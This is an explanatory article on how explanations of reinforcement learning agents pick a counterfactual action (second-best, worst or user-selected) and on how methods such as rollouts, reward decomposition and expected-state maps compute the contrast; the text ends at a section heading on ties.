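# Choosing the counterfactual action in explanations of agent policies: second-best, worst and user-selected alternatives

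## What is a counterfactual action, and why must an explanation choose one?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Explainable reinforcement learning tries to make the behaviour of such agents understandable to people. Many of its methods explain why an agent took a particular action in a particular situation. A common kind of explanation compares this action with another that the agent could have taken in the same situation, called the counterfactual action. An agent usually has several alternatives, so a person or a rule has to choose one. The usual choices are the agent's second-best action, its worst action, and an action that the user names.

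### States, actions, rewards and Q-values

Researchers usually describe an agent's task as a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state and takes one of the available actions. A transition function gives the probability of each possible next state, and a reward function scores the step with a number. In a driving simulator, the state might consist of the positions and speeds of the agent's car and the four nearest cars ahead. The actions would include braking or changing lane, and a crash would bring a negative reward.

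The agent's policy, written π, is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state. A deterministic policy maps each state to a single action, while a stochastic policy gives every action a probability and the agent picks one at random according to those probabilities.

Training looks for the policy with the highest return, which is the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 is worth 9 if it comes one step later and about 4.8 if it comes seven steps later. The Q-value applies this sum to a particular choice. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, defines it as the return to expect from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on:

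Q(s,a) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … ], where the first state is s, the first action is a, and π picks every later action.

The E is the average over whatever is random in the environment. A value-based agent learns estimates of these numbers and picks the action with the highest estimate, its preferred action.

Q-values are defined for every action in a state, including those the agent never takes there, so they are convenient for comparing a choice with its alternatives. By definition, the Q-value of an alternative action assumes that the agent departs from its policy for one step and then returns to it. The Q-value of braking is therefore the value of braking once and then driving as usual, and does not measure how well a generally slower driver would do. *TalkToAgent* (2025), which describes a system that uses large language models to answer questions about agents, treats the single-timestep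 question ("why not action b instead of a at time t?") as the form earlier work used, and extends it so that the alternative action can last for a whole interval.

A single Q-value measures how good an action is overall, but not which kinds of reward make it good. If the designer splits the reward into kinds before training, the Q-value splits the same way. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) writes this reward decomposition as Q(s,a) = Σ Q_c(s,a), with one term for each kind of reward c.

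Suppose a car is in the middle lane of a three-lane road, behind a slow one. It can move right, move left, slow down, speed up, or keep its lane and speed ("idle"). It earns reward for changing lanes, driving fast and being in the right-hand lane, and loses reward for crashing. The numbers below are invented, but the setting follows the highway simulator that Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023) used to train their agents in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*. They chose it partly because it has no destination and no single correct way to drive. Agents with different rewards drive differently, and all of them may be reasonable.

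| Action | Lane change | Speed | Right-hand lane | Collision | Total Q(s,a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 12 |
| Left | 3 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 11 |
| Slower | 1 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 7 |
| Idle | 1 | 3 | 4 | −2 | 6 |
| Faster | 1 | 5 | 4 | −14 | −4 |

Each entry is a discounted total over the future. Slowing down still scores 1 for lane changes because the car will probably change lanes later. The agent moves right because that action has the highest total.

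### Why this rather than that?

When a self-driving car moves right, a passenger may ask why. "Because moving right scored 12" is true but almost useless. A full account of how the agent computed that score would have to cover its entire learned function and its expectations about the road ahead, which the passenger doesn't want either. Philosophers have encountered the same difficulty with explanation in general.

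Peter Lipton's *Contrastive Explanation* (1990) starts from the view that to explain an event is to give its cause. But any event has many causes, and most of them don't help the person asking. Lipton's *Making a Difference* discusses a famine in India. An Indian peasant may explain it by the drought, and a World Health Organization official by the government's failure to stock food. Both are right, because they are answering different questions. The drought may explain why the famine happened this year rather than in other years, and the lack of reserves may explain why it happened in India rather than in other countries. So a cause that explains why an event happened rather than one alternative may not explain why it happened rather than another.

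Lipton argues that an explanation of why someone did one thing rather than another must cite something that made a difference between the two. He takes an example from the philosopher David Lewis, who went to Monash University rather than to Oxford in 1979. The invitation from Monash explains this choice, provided that Oxford did not invite him too. Lewis's wish to be where he had good friends was also a cause of his going to Monash, but it does not explain the choice, since he had good friends at Oxford as well. Lewis's own account required a cause of the actual event that would not have been a cause of the alternative. Lipton objects that the Monash invitation would meet this requirement even if both universities had invited Lewis, and in that case it would not explain why he went to one rather than the other.

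Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) surveyed more than 250 social science publications and brought this literature to computer scientists. Following Lipton, it calls the event that occurred the *fact* and the event that did not occur the *foil*. In Miller's example, someone asks, "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" The answer "because she was hot" works if the foil is leaving the door closed. It fails if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain that equally well.

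The same test works on the driving table. Moving right scores 6 points more than idling, and 2 of those points come from the collision column, so avoiding a crash is part of the reason for moving right rather than idling. Moving right scores 5 points more than slowing down, but none of those points come from the collision column, because both actions score 0 there. An explanation that mentioned safety would therefore be partly right for the first comparison and wrong for the second, although the car, the road and the manoeuvre are the same. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) conclude more generally in *BXRL*, a paper on explaining recurring patterns in agents' behaviour, that the same fact has different explanations depending on the foil the questioner has in mind.

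Contrasting the action with simply not taking it does not avoid the choice. Miller reports Lipton's argument that answering "why P rather than not-P?" is equivalent to giving all the causes of P, which is the complete account that the contrast was meant to avoid. "Not moving right" also covers four different actions in the driving example, with Q-values ranging from 11 down to −4.

In an objection that Miller includes in his review, Van Bouwel and Weber hold that some why-questions have no foil and ask about a plain fact. They suggest that people ask these out of curiosity about how something fits into the world, and ask contrastive questions when something has surprised them. A plain-fact question calls for an uninterrupted causal chain. The objection seems fair in some cases, and an engineer who wants to trace a decision through a network may be asking that kind of question. It is less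 relevant to the passenger, who is more likely to have asked because the car did something unexpected. Miller also gives a practical argument for contrasts, which is that a person who supplies a foil shows which part of the agent's behaviour they do not understand. However, people seldom supply one. Besch and Gerstenberg (2026) note in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'* that listeners usually have to infer the foil from context.

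### Changing the action and changing the state

The word "counterfactual" has a second use in this field that is easily confused with the first. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, describe this sense, which comes from supervised learning, where a model assigns labels to inputs. There, a counterfactual explanation describes how the input would have to change for the model to give a different output. For example, someone whose loan application was rejected might learn which details would have led to approval.

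Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021) applied this idea to agents that play Atari games in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*. For an agent that takes action a in state s, a counterfactual state s′ is a minimally changed version of s in which the policy picks another action a′. In one example, from Space Invaders, the agent moves left and shoots in the original frame but moves right when one enemy is removed. The equivalent for the driving example would be "if there had been a lorry in the right-hand lane, the car would have moved left".

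A counterfactual action instead changes only what the agent does and leaves the state as it was, including the slow car and empty lanes. Rachum and colleagues write the two kinds of contrast as differences in probability. An action contrast, π(a_P | o) − π(a_Q | o), is how much more likely the agent is to take action a_P than a_Q given the same observation o. An observation contrast, π(a | o_P) − π(a | o_Q), is how much more likely the agent is to take the same action a given observation o_P than given o_Q.

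Both senses are in use. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) uses "counterfactual" for a similar state in which the agent would act differently. Saulières also reserves "counterfactual explanation" for changes to the input, and classifies the method of Amitai and colleagues separately, among those that explain an action by its expected outcomes. Gajcin and Dusparic argue that an explanation could vary the agent's goal, its preference among objectives, the events it meets and its expectations, as well as the features of the state. Suppose that speed counted double in the driving example and the rest of the policy stayed the same. Moving left would then total 17 and moving right 16, so the agent would move left. This also explains the choice, but it does so by changing the agent's objectives, without starting from a counterfactual action.

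Miller's terms help distinguish the two senses. A foil is a hypothetical alternative to the event being explained, while a counterfactual in the stricter sense is a hypothetical alternative to one of its causes. The untaken lane change is a foil, and the imaginary lorry is a change to a cause. Lipton observes that it is fairly clear what would have happened later if something had been different earlier, but much less clear what would have been different earlier if the later event had not happened. If a match had not lit, for example, we could not tell whether anyone had struck it. Similarly, it is clearer what would follow if the car moved left than what would have had to be different for it to do so. The latter question has many answers, and Olson and colleagues settle on one by requiring the change to be minimal.

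Their method still requires an action a′ to be chosen first, because it searches a compressed representation of the game state for the nearest point at which a′ is the policy's most probable action. For the explanations they showed to participants, Olson and colleagues chose the action that required the largest change to that representation, excluding the action of doing nothing. A different rule for choosing a′ would have given participants different explanations of the same agent.

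### The three usual picks

Let A be the set of actions available to the agent in state s, and let a* be its preferred action, which has the highest Q-value. The three counterfactual actions are as follows.

| Counterfactual action | Definition | In the driving example |
|---|---|---|
| Second-best | argmax of Q(s,a) over all actions in A except a* | Left (11) |
| Worst | argmin of Q(s,a) over all actions in A | Faster (−4) |
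| User-selected | Any action in A except a*, named by the user | Slower (7), if the user asks "why not slow down?" |

"Argmax" and "argmin" mean the action with the highest or lowest Q-value, not the value itself. The second-best and worst definitions need only the agent's Q-values, so a program can apply them to every state without human input. The user-selected action cannot be calculated from the table. Neither of the other two definitions would pick slowing down or idling in this state.

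If the agent has only two actions, all three definitions give the same counterfactual action. If two actions tie for second place, the program needs another rule to choose between them. If every action has the same Q-value, there is no preferred action to explain, at least in terms of value.

Many agents do not have Q-values. The Atari agent of Olson and colleagues, for example, outputs a probability for each action and a single estimate of how good the state is. For such an agent, the second most probable action replaces the one with the second-highest Q-value, and the least probable action replaces the one with the lowest. The two orderings can differ because a probability measures how often the policy would take an action, not how much reward would follow. Training may leave nearly all the probability on moving right even though moving left would do almost as well, and the order of the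 remaining actions, at a fraction of a per cent each, may then mean little. A stochastic policy also takes its second most probable action some of the time, so the alternative in the explanation is something the agent does on other occasions in the same state.

The definitions also assume a short list of separate actions. If the agent sets a steering angle, which can take any value in a range, there is usually no second-best action, because an angle very close to the preferred one will be nearly as good, and there is always a closer one. *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a separate formulation for such cases and has a different aim: to find alternative actions that would have led to a better outcome than the agent achieved.

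When the agent's actions form a discrete list, as in the driving example, the explanation's designer must still choose which alternative to show. Amitai and colleagues are unusually explicit about their choice. Their method, COViz, shows the outcomes of the agent's action and one alternative side by side. They "assume" that the most relevant alternative is the agent's second-best choice, on the grounds that it is the most likely alternative and often gives non-expert users the most informative contrast.

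Both reasons are open to question. The agents in Amitai and colleagues' studies were value-based, and once trained, such an agent takes the action with the highest Q-value, so "most likely" can hardly mean more than next in the agent's ranking. They also describe the foil as something the user might have expected to happen. If the agent's car is behind a slow one, a passenger may well have expected it to brake, and the agent's rating of 11 for moving left has no bearing on that expectation. Experiments would have to show whether the second-best action is the most informative contrast for non-experts, and their studies used no other alternative. COViz has a setting for the choice of alternative, and the paper mentions the worst action and a user-selected action as other options, but leaves both to future work.

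## How is the contrast computed once an alternative is chosen?

Once a person or a rule has picked the counterfactual action, a program compares its consequences with those of the preferred action. The program can run both actions in a simulator and show the outcomes, subtract one action's Q-value from the other's separately for each kind of reward, or compare maps of the states the agent expects to visit after each action. Saulières counts 31 works that explain an action by its expected outcomes, as these methods do, and 54 that explain it by the features of the state that influenced it.

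All three calculations assume, as the Q-value does, that the agent departs from its policy for only one step, even though their results look very different on a screen. The alternative can therefore look more harmless than the user would expect.

### Running both actions in a simulator

COViz, the method of Amitai and colleagues, relies on rollouts, which are simulated runs of the agent from a given state. The algorithm works as follows:

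1. Start a simulation and let the agent act. In each state s, look up its preferred action and the counterfactual action.
2. Force the agent to take the counterfactual action once.
3. Let the agent's policy choose every later action until the simulation is k steps past s, and record the states along the way.
4. Rewind the simulation to s, take the preferred action, and repeat the procedure in the next state.
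5. When all the simulations have ended, pair each recorded branch with the k states that the agent really went through after s.

The forced action is the first of the k steps. In the user studies k was 7, so the agent followed its own policy for the other six. Viewers saw both outcomes in one video, with a red rectangle marking the counterfactual car. The rectangle started around the real car and moved away from it as the paths diverged.

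Amitai and colleagues chose k to suit the highway simulator, so that the video has enough steps for the consequences to appear but not so many that it increasingly reflects later situations. Branching at every state takes a lot of computation, since an 80-step run needs 560 extra simulated steps, but the program does this only once, in advance. For the studies, it ran 200 simulations of each agent. These produced too many pairs of paths for anyone to watch, so the program ranked them and showed participants four scenes per agent.

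Both the branching and the ranking come from DISAGREEMENTS, an algorithm that *I Don't Think So* (Amitai and Amir, 2021) presented for comparing two agents. One agent, the Leader, controls the car. In every state, the program checks what the other agent, the Disagreer, would do. If the two would act differently, the Disagreer takes over for a fixed number of steps (ten in the highway simulator). The program then returns to the state where they disagreed, and the Leader continues. The agents then swap roles, because the Leader's actions determine which states come up.

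Instead of a second agent, COViz uses the same agent after one forced action, so the same policy controls both cars from the second step onwards. The Disagreer follows its own policy for the whole branch, which may keep leading it to drive differently.

Even two different agents can soon end up in the same place. Amitai and Amir give the example of overtaking a vehicle on the left or on the right. Each agent may rate the other's choice as poor, yet a few steps later they may reach the same state with little or no effect on what follows. For this reason, Amitai and Amir scored disagreements by where the two paths ended. COViz uses the same score, called last-state importance:

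Im(s) = | V(p_k) − V(q_k) |

Here p_k is the state that the agent reaches k steps after s if it starts with the preferred action, and q_k is the state it reaches if it starts with the alternative. V is the value of a state, meaning the expected return if the agent follows its policy from there. For a value-based agent, V is the highest Q-value in that state. DISAGREEMENTS combines state values from two agents whose Q-values may be on different scales, so it rescales each agent's values to between 0 and 1 before adding them.

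Some evidence suggests that people can use this kind of display. In an experiment with 74 participants, Amitai and Amir showed one group the disagreements between pairs of agents playing Frogger, a game in which a frog has to cross a road and a river. The other group saw separate summaries of each agent's most important moments. The first group identified the better agent significantly more often for all three pairs. In a second experiment, 45 participants judged which traits were dominant in agents driving on a highway. Showing disagreements had a significant advantage in only one comparison, and the researchers attributed most of that advantage to an unrepresentative set of scenes in the rival summary. Both experiments compared agents with different policies, so they do not show how well people learn from one agent's forced deviations.

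A rollout shows events that a non-expert can recognise, such as a car getting stuck behind a lorry. But the program needs a simulator that it can rewind, and each video shows only one possible future. If the other cars behave randomly, part of the difference between the two paths may be due to chance. Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* that a limited set of sampled paths captures only a fraction of what might happen. They add that if the simulator is a learned model, small errors accumulate over a long rollout.

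### Subtracting Q-values one kind of reward at a time

A video also leaves the viewer to guess which differences mattered to the agent. The counterfactual car may finish in another lane, at a lower speed and closer to other traffic, and the agent may care about only one of these. Reward decomposition addresses this directly. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (2019), define a reward difference explanation as the list of differences

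Δ_c = Q_c(s,a₁) − Q_c(s,a₂)

with one entry for each kind of reward c, where a₁ is the action that the agent prefers to a₂. A positive entry is a reason for the preference and a negative one is a reason against it. The entries add up to the difference between the two total Q-values, and a program can draw them as a bar chart.

With ten kinds of reward, the chart has ten bars and may overwhelm the reader. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore also define a minimal sufficient explanation, which contains the fewest advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages. Let d be the total size of the disadvantages, that is, the sum of |Δ_c| over every c for which Δ_c is negative. Then

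MSX⁺ = the smallest set of reward kinds whose Δ_c add up to more than d.

A program finds this set by adding advantages from the largest downwards until their sum exceeds d. The explanation also includes the disadvantages that make all of these advantages necessary. Let v be the sum of the advantages in MSX⁺ without the smallest one. Then

MSX⁻ = the smallest set of reward kinds whose −Δ_c add up to more than v.

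Suppose that a car with five kinds of reward prefers moving left to slowing down. The numbers are invented.

| Action | Speed | Lane change | Comfort | Right-hand lane | Fuel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 9 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 20 |
| Slower | 5 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 18 |

The differences are +4, +3, +1, −5 and −1, so the disadvantages total d = 6. The speed advantage of 4 does not exceed d, but speed and lane changing together give 7, so these two form MSX⁺. Removing lane changing from MSX⁺ leaves a sum v of 4. The right-hand-lane disadvantage of 5 exceeds v on its own, so it is the only member of MSX⁻. Comfort and fuel are in neither set, so the explanation is that the car moved left because of speed and lane changing, although this reduces its time in the right-hand lane.

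Sometimes there are no disadvantages to outweigh. In the driving example from the previous section, moving right is at least as good as slowing down on every kind of reward. Juozapaitis and colleagues leave both sets empty when all the reasons are positive, to indicate that the agent considers one action better in every respect. (Read literally, their formula would still require one advantage, since an empty set adds up to 0 and 0 is not more than 0.)

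The result also depends on how the designer divided the reward. If the five-reward car's speed reward had been split into two rewards worth +2 each, MSX⁺ would need three members and MSX⁻ two, even though the car would behave the same way. A short explanation may therefore reflect a convenient choice of categories as much as a simple decision.

The parts of the Q-value must also be computed for the same future behavior. An earlier method called HRA learns each part separately, as if the agent would pursue only that kind of reward from then on. Juozapaitis and colleagues report an HRA agent failing in Cliffworld, a small grid with cliffs, gold, treasure and a monster. Directly below the treasure, the agent kept moving right into a wall until the run ended. Its Q-value for gold included gold it could still collect later if it did not end the run by taking the treasure. But the agent never went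 to collect that gold, because its overall policy was to keep hitting the wall.

Juozapaitis and colleagues' method, drQ, first finds the action a⁺ with the highest total Q-value in the next state s′. It then moves every part Q_c(s,a) towards r_c + γQ_c(s′,a⁺), so that all the parts are values for the same overall policy. They prove that the parts converge to their correct values when the agent stores them in a table. Convergence matters especially for counterfactual actions, because the explanation needs accurate values for actions the trained agent does not take.

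In another of their case studies, the agent has to land a spacecraft safely. The simulator's designers had added shaping rewards, which guide learning by rewarding intermediate progress. Near the landing pad, the minimal sufficient explanation for firing the main engine rather than doing nothing consisted mainly of shaping rewards for velocity and distance to the pad, although one would expect the agent to fire it to avoid a crash. This finding was useful to the researchers, who wanted the agent to prioritize a safe landing, and the total Q-values would not have revealed it.

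### Comparing the states the agent expects

Reward differences show what the agent expects to gain but don't include the states it expects to visit. Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, add this information by learning a map H(s,a) alongside each Q-value. The map has an entry for every state-action pair, giving the number of times the agent expects to encounter that pair after taking action a in state s, with later visits counting for less if there is a discount.

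The agent learns the map in almost the same way as it learns the Q-value. After an action takes it from s to s′, the two updates are

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[ r + γQ(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

H(s,a) ← H(s,a) + α[ 1(s,a) + γH(s′,a′) − H(s,a) ]

where α is the learning rate and a′ is the preferred action in s′. The only change is that 1(s,a), a map with a 1 for the current state and action and 0 everywhere else, takes the place of the reward r. The Q-value adds up future rewards and the map adds up future visits.

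The two therefore fit together. If a program multiplies each entry of H(s,a) by the reward for that state and action and adds the results, it gets Q(s,a). Yau and colleagues prove that this holds at every stage of training if both tables start at zero and the reward depends only on the state and action. To compare the best action with the second-best, they subtract one map from the other:

G = H(s,a_best) − H(s,a_second)

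Positive entries mark places the agent expects to visit more often after its best action than after the alternative, and negative entries mark the reverse. Weighted by the rewards, the entries add up to the difference in Q-values. In a simulated taxi task, subtracting the maps showed a state in which the best and second-best actions led to different but equally good routes. In another state, the second-best action would have left the taxi stuck in place.

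Yau and colleagues argue that the agent has to learn these maps during training, because many different futures can have the same Q-value and so nobody can reconstruct the maps from its Q-values afterwards. Their proof uses a small example in which an agent can move from the starting state to either of two states, and its best action in each earns a reward of 2. The starting state is therefore worth 2 whichever way the agent intends to go, so nobody can tell from that value which way it intends to go.

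The proof rules out recovering expected states from the Q-values alone, but the trained agent can still be run again to record where it goes, and in their taxi experiment Ruggeri and colleagues trained a predictor of future events after training the policy. A new run shows what the agent will do, which may differ from the expectations behind its Q-values. Yau and colleagues give the example of a blackjack player trained on a small, fixed set of past games. Its map showed that it overestimated its chance of going bust after drawing a card, which explained why it stopped drawing early. A simulation would have shown the early stopping but not the mistaken expectation behind it.

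The maps grow quickly with the size of the task. The taxi task has only 500 states and 6 actions, but a complete table of maps would have 3,000 × 3,000 entries, or 9 million. For agents whose Q-values came from neural networks, Yau and colleagues used networks to approximate the maps too, but this lost the guarantee of consistency and the resulting contrasts were noticeably fuzzier. They acknowledge that the method works best on small problems whose states are easy to draw.

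### The single-deviation problem

A passenger who asks why the car did not slow down probably has in mind a car that slows down and stays behind the vehicle in front. But the Q-value is calculated for only one step of braking, after which the car may immediately overtake. If the agent can easily undo the braking, slowing down will seem to make almost no difference.

Each part of a decomposed Q-value, each map of expected states and each COViz simulation assumes that the agent returns to its policy after one action. In COViz, the viewer can at least see the car turn back.

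A short derivation shows where the cost of a deviation goes. Stop the clock k steps after state s. The Q-value of an action consists of the rewards the agent collects during those steps and the discounted value of the state it has then reached:

Q(s,a) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(k−1) r_k + γ^k V(s_k) ]

Let R(p) be the discounted sum of the k rewards on the path that begins with the preferred action a*, and R(q) the same sum on the path that begins with the alternative b. Subtracting the two Q-values gives

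Q(s,a*) − Q(s,b) = E[ R(p) − R(q) ] + γ^k E[ V(p_k) − V(q_k) ]

The difference in Q-values is therefore the difference in rewards along the way plus the discounted difference in value between the states reached. This holds exactly for the true Q-values of a policy and approximately for the estimates of a well-trained network. Changing k moves rewards from one part of the sum to the other without changing the total.

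Last-state importance is |V(p_k) − V(q_k)|, computed from a single pair of simulated paths. It leaves out the rewards along the way, the discount γ^k and the sign of the difference. The utility lost by choosing the alternative is the whole difference in Q-values, which can differ greatly from last-state importance, although Amitai and colleagues describe the measure as an estimate of that loss. The following cases use invented numbers, with k = 7 and γ = 0.9, so γ^k is about 0.48.

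| What happens after the alternative | Difference in rewards over 7 steps | Difference in value of the states reached | Difference in Q-values | Last-state importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The car loses some reward and returns to its original path | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| The car earns as much at first but ends up in a worse position | 0 | 10 | 4.8 | 10 |
| The car earns less at first but ends up in a better position | 6 | −10 | 1.2 | 10 |

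The top row explains a problem Amitai and colleagues encountered. Before settling on last-state importance, they tried choosing scenes in which the agent's actions had very different Q-values, a common way to find important moments. The counterfactual paths in these scenes were almost identical to the real ones because the agents had a strong incentive to return to their original path.

An agent might earn 5 points for every step it spends in the right-hand lane. If it is forced into the left-hand lane, it loses 5 points and its policy returns it to the right-hand lane on the next step. If nothing else has changed, the Q-values of the two actions differ by 5, but the car ends up in the same place either way. Raising the reward for the right-hand lane increases this difference, but it also gives the agent more reason to return. Choosing scenes by the difference in Q-values can therefore favour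 those in which the agent immediately undoes the alternative.

The identical paths may have another explanation. Scores of this kind compare the preferred action with either the second-best or the worst action. If the score used the worst action but the video showed the second-best, a scene could rank highly because of a crash that the video didn't show.

Large differences in Q-values do not always come from recoverable mistakes. In Cliffworld, one step over a cliff ends the run, and no policy can undo it. Amitai and colleagues note that the effect depends on the domain. On an open highway the agent can easily change back, so scoring alternatives by where the cars end up gives more visible contrasts. But this score would be 0 for the quick return in the table, even though that alternative loses the agent more reward in total than either of the others.

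Ruggeri and colleagues' method predicts the expected reward, or the probability of an event, at each future step after each action. Comparing these predictions for two actions shows whether the advantage comes from a single bad step or builds up over time. In one of their taxi examples, the agent prefers moving south to moving east. After moving south, it will most likely pick up its passenger at step 2 and drop them off at step 7, although it has about a 50% chance of running out of fuel at step 6. After moving east, it refuels first. The advantage of moving south is decisive by step 29.

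The predictions are less reliable for actions the agent does not take. Average errors were small for all actions, but the largest error in the predicted probability of a movement was 0.78 for actions the policy had not selected and 0.28 for those it had. The largest error was also greater for unselected actions in four of the other five kinds of event. A contrast uses the predictions for both the selected and the unselected action, so an explanation may be badly wrong in a particular state even when the average error is small.

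### Longer deviations and continuous actions

Simulating more steps helps when an action's consequences are slow to appear. Ruggeri and colleagues show that if rewards lie between −1 and 1, stopping the calculation after k steps leaves out at most γ^k / (1 − γ) of an action's value. With γ = 0.9, the maximum possible value is 10 and this limit is about 4.8 after 7 steps and 0.4 after 30, so a 7-step comparison can miss a great deal.

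But a longer rollout cannot separate paths that have already rejoined. Once both cars are in the same state, the same policy controls them, and any later difference is due to chance. Last-state importance also becomes a poorer guide to the total loss as k grows. After 30 steps, a difference of 10 in the value of the final states contributes only about 0.4 to the difference in Q-values, but last-state importance is still 10.

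As a remedy, Amitai and colleagues propose forcing a sequence of actions instead of a single one. If the car has to brake for five steps, as *TalkToAgent* would allow, it cannot overtake on the second. The value of such a sequence is not an ordinary Q-value, because the agent returns to its policy only after the last forced action. The program has to simulate the sequence or learn its value separately.

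Someone also has to choose the sequence, and with five actions and seven steps there are 5⁷ = 78,125 possibilities. Taking the one with the second-highest expected return would probably not help, since it is likely to differ from the best sequence in one small, recoverable detail. Repeating a single action is simpler but may be unreasonable, as when the car has to keep moving left after reaching the leftmost lane. DISAGREEMENTS avoids this problem by letting a different policy control the whole branch. A program could do the same with a policy built from a user's question.

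When actions are continuous, such as a steering angle or a dose of insulin, the highest-valued alternatives are nearly the same as the preferred action, so making the agent take one would barely change its path. A designer could require the alternative to differ by some minimum amount, but would then have to choose that amount.

*Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* gets round this by searching for a whole sequence of alternative actions. The sequence has to earn more reward than the original while staying as close to it as possible. The distance between the original actions a_i and the alternatives a′_i is

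D = Σ |a_i − a′_i| / ( |a_i| + δ )

where δ is a small positive number that prevents division by zero. Each change counts in proportion to the original action, so doubling a small dose of insulin adds about as much distance as doubling a large one. The search trains a new policy to maximise G − λD, where G is the total reward of the new sequence and λ sets how strongly to penalise the distance. It can also respect constraints, for example by keeping to a prescribed dose whenever the patient's blood glucose is low.

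In one example, a simulated patient's insulin doses over an hour earned a total reward of 12.8, and the method found a similar sequence that earned 13.7. In experiments with a simulated spacecraft, it found a better sequence for 81% of the test cases, compared with 61% for running the original policy again. The test set had only 12 cases.

The two tasks also differ in how long an action's effects last. A change in engine throttle affects the spacecraft immediately but briefly, while a dose of insulin takes time to work and affects the patient for much longer. Forcing a single action may therefore be a fair test of an insulin dose but reveal almost nothing about a burst of throttle.

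Requiring a higher reward suits a doctor reviewing a treatment. But a passenger who asks why the car did not brake may have in mind an alternative sequence that would have been worse, and the search excludes all of these.

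## What does the second-best action reveal, and when does it reveal little?

The second-best action is the alternative that came closest to being chosen. Comparing it with the preferred action sets aside what the two have in common and shows which differences led the agent to choose one over the other. This works well when the two actions lead to different outcomes and the agent ranks them reliably. But the comparison reveals little when the second-best action is nearly the same as the preferred one, just as good, or ranked second only because of a small error in the agent's estimates, as is often the case.

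### The trade-off behind a close decision

In the driving example, the car moves right (total Q-value 12), and its second-best action is moving left (11). Subtracting the Q-values for left from those for right gives 0 for lane changes, −2 for speed, +3 for the right-hand lane and 0 for collisions, a net advantage of 1. The agent gave up some speed for the right-hand lane. Collisions did not affect the choice between these two actions because neither puts the car at risk.

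Slowing down would be a much less informative contrast. It is no better than moving right on any kind of reward, so the agent gave up nothing by rejecting it.

A comparison with a close rival also reveals more about how strongly the agent weighs its rewards. Suppose we multiply all the speed values by a factor w and leave the rest of the policy unchanged. Moving right then totals 8 + 4w and moving left 5 + 6w, so the agent moves right only if w is below 1.5. The contrast with moving left therefore shows the user that speed cannot matter to the agent much more than it already does. The contrast with slowing down, which totals 5 + 2w, sets no upper limit, because moving right has the higher total for every positive w.

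These differences depend on both how heavily the agent weights a kind of reward and how much of that reward is at stake. The +3 for the right-hand lane might come from a large reward for a few steps or a small reward for many. A viewer therefore can't conclude from this state alone that the agent generally prefers the right-hand lane to speed, and would need to see other states to check.

### Is it the most likely alternative?

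Amitai and colleagues assumed that the second-best action is the most likely alternative. Whether it is depends on how the agent picks its actions.

Some agents sample their actions, giving higher probability to those with higher Q-values. A common rule makes the probability of each action proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/τ), where the temperature τ controls how random the choices are. With τ = 1, the car would move right 73% of the time, left 27%, and do anything else less than 1% of the time, so the assumption clearly holds. With τ = 10, moving left is still the most likely alternative at 28%, but the other three together have a probability of 41%.

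A greedy agent takes its preferred action and normally tries others only during training. It usually does this by occasionally picking an action at random, as the agents of Yau and colleagues did. If a car with five actions picks at random among all five 10% of the time, it takes each of the four alternatives 2% of the time, so the second-best action is no more likely than the worst.

The assumption makes more sense for a greedy agent if "likely" refers to what the agent might have preferred if its training had gone slightly differently. If each Q-value in the driving example has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, there is about a 24% chance that moving left would rank above moving right, compared with 0.02% for slowing down. But on this reading, the second-best action is a likely alternative only to the extent that the agent's ranking is unreliable.

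Recent work often chooses the alternative in other ways. *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* criticises Amitai and colleagues for selecting counterfactual actions "heuristically", a word Amitai and colleagues also use to describe their selection. Saulières reviews six works that compare an agent's sequence of actions with a counterfactual one. Two build the alternative from the user's question, one uses evolutionary search and two use dynamic programming. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) deals with agents with explicit goals and plans. When the user does not state an alternative, its method combines the explanations for every action the agent could have taken instead at a shared decision point.

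Rachum and colleagues define their action contrast for any pair of actions, however the agent ranks them. For example, they ask why a car overtook rather than stayed in its lane. They also measure tailgating by how rarely a car slows down when it is close to the one ahead. Slowing down is the natural alternative to tailgating, even if the agent ranks it last.

### Near-duplicates

Many agents have several actions that do almost the same thing. In the Atari game Gopher, a farmer protects carrots from a burrowing gopher, and the player can move left, press the fire button, or do both at once. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, examined a moment when their agent moved left without firing. Their agent earned 0.8 for hitting the gopher and 0.15 for filling a hole, and they compared its Q-values for moving left with and without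 firing:

| Action | Gopher | Ground | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.882 | 0.683 | 1.565 |
| Left and fire | 0.486 | 0.730 | 1.216 |
| Difference | +0.396 | −0.047 | +0.349 |

Lu and colleagues conclude that the gopher explains the preference. They interpret the agent as getting into position to hit the gopher and fill the hole with one well-timed strike, which would earn both rewards. The comparison helps explain why the farmer had not struck yet, but not why he ran left, because he runs left in both cases.

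In another scene, the agent moved right, and its second-best action was to fire on the spot. This choice is more visible, but Lu and colleagues still describe the reason for it as visually unclear. They had to look at the following state to work out that the agent planned to move right and then fire.

Near-duplicates come from the way the designer divided up the actions. Suppose the designer of the driving agent adds a gentler way of moving right, with the same rewards except that speed earns 3.9 instead of 4. Its total is 11.9, so it becomes the second-best action. The car still moves right exactly as before, but the explanation now gives a 0.1 gain in speed as the only advantage, whereas in the contrast with moving left, speed was what the agent gave up.

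### Ties
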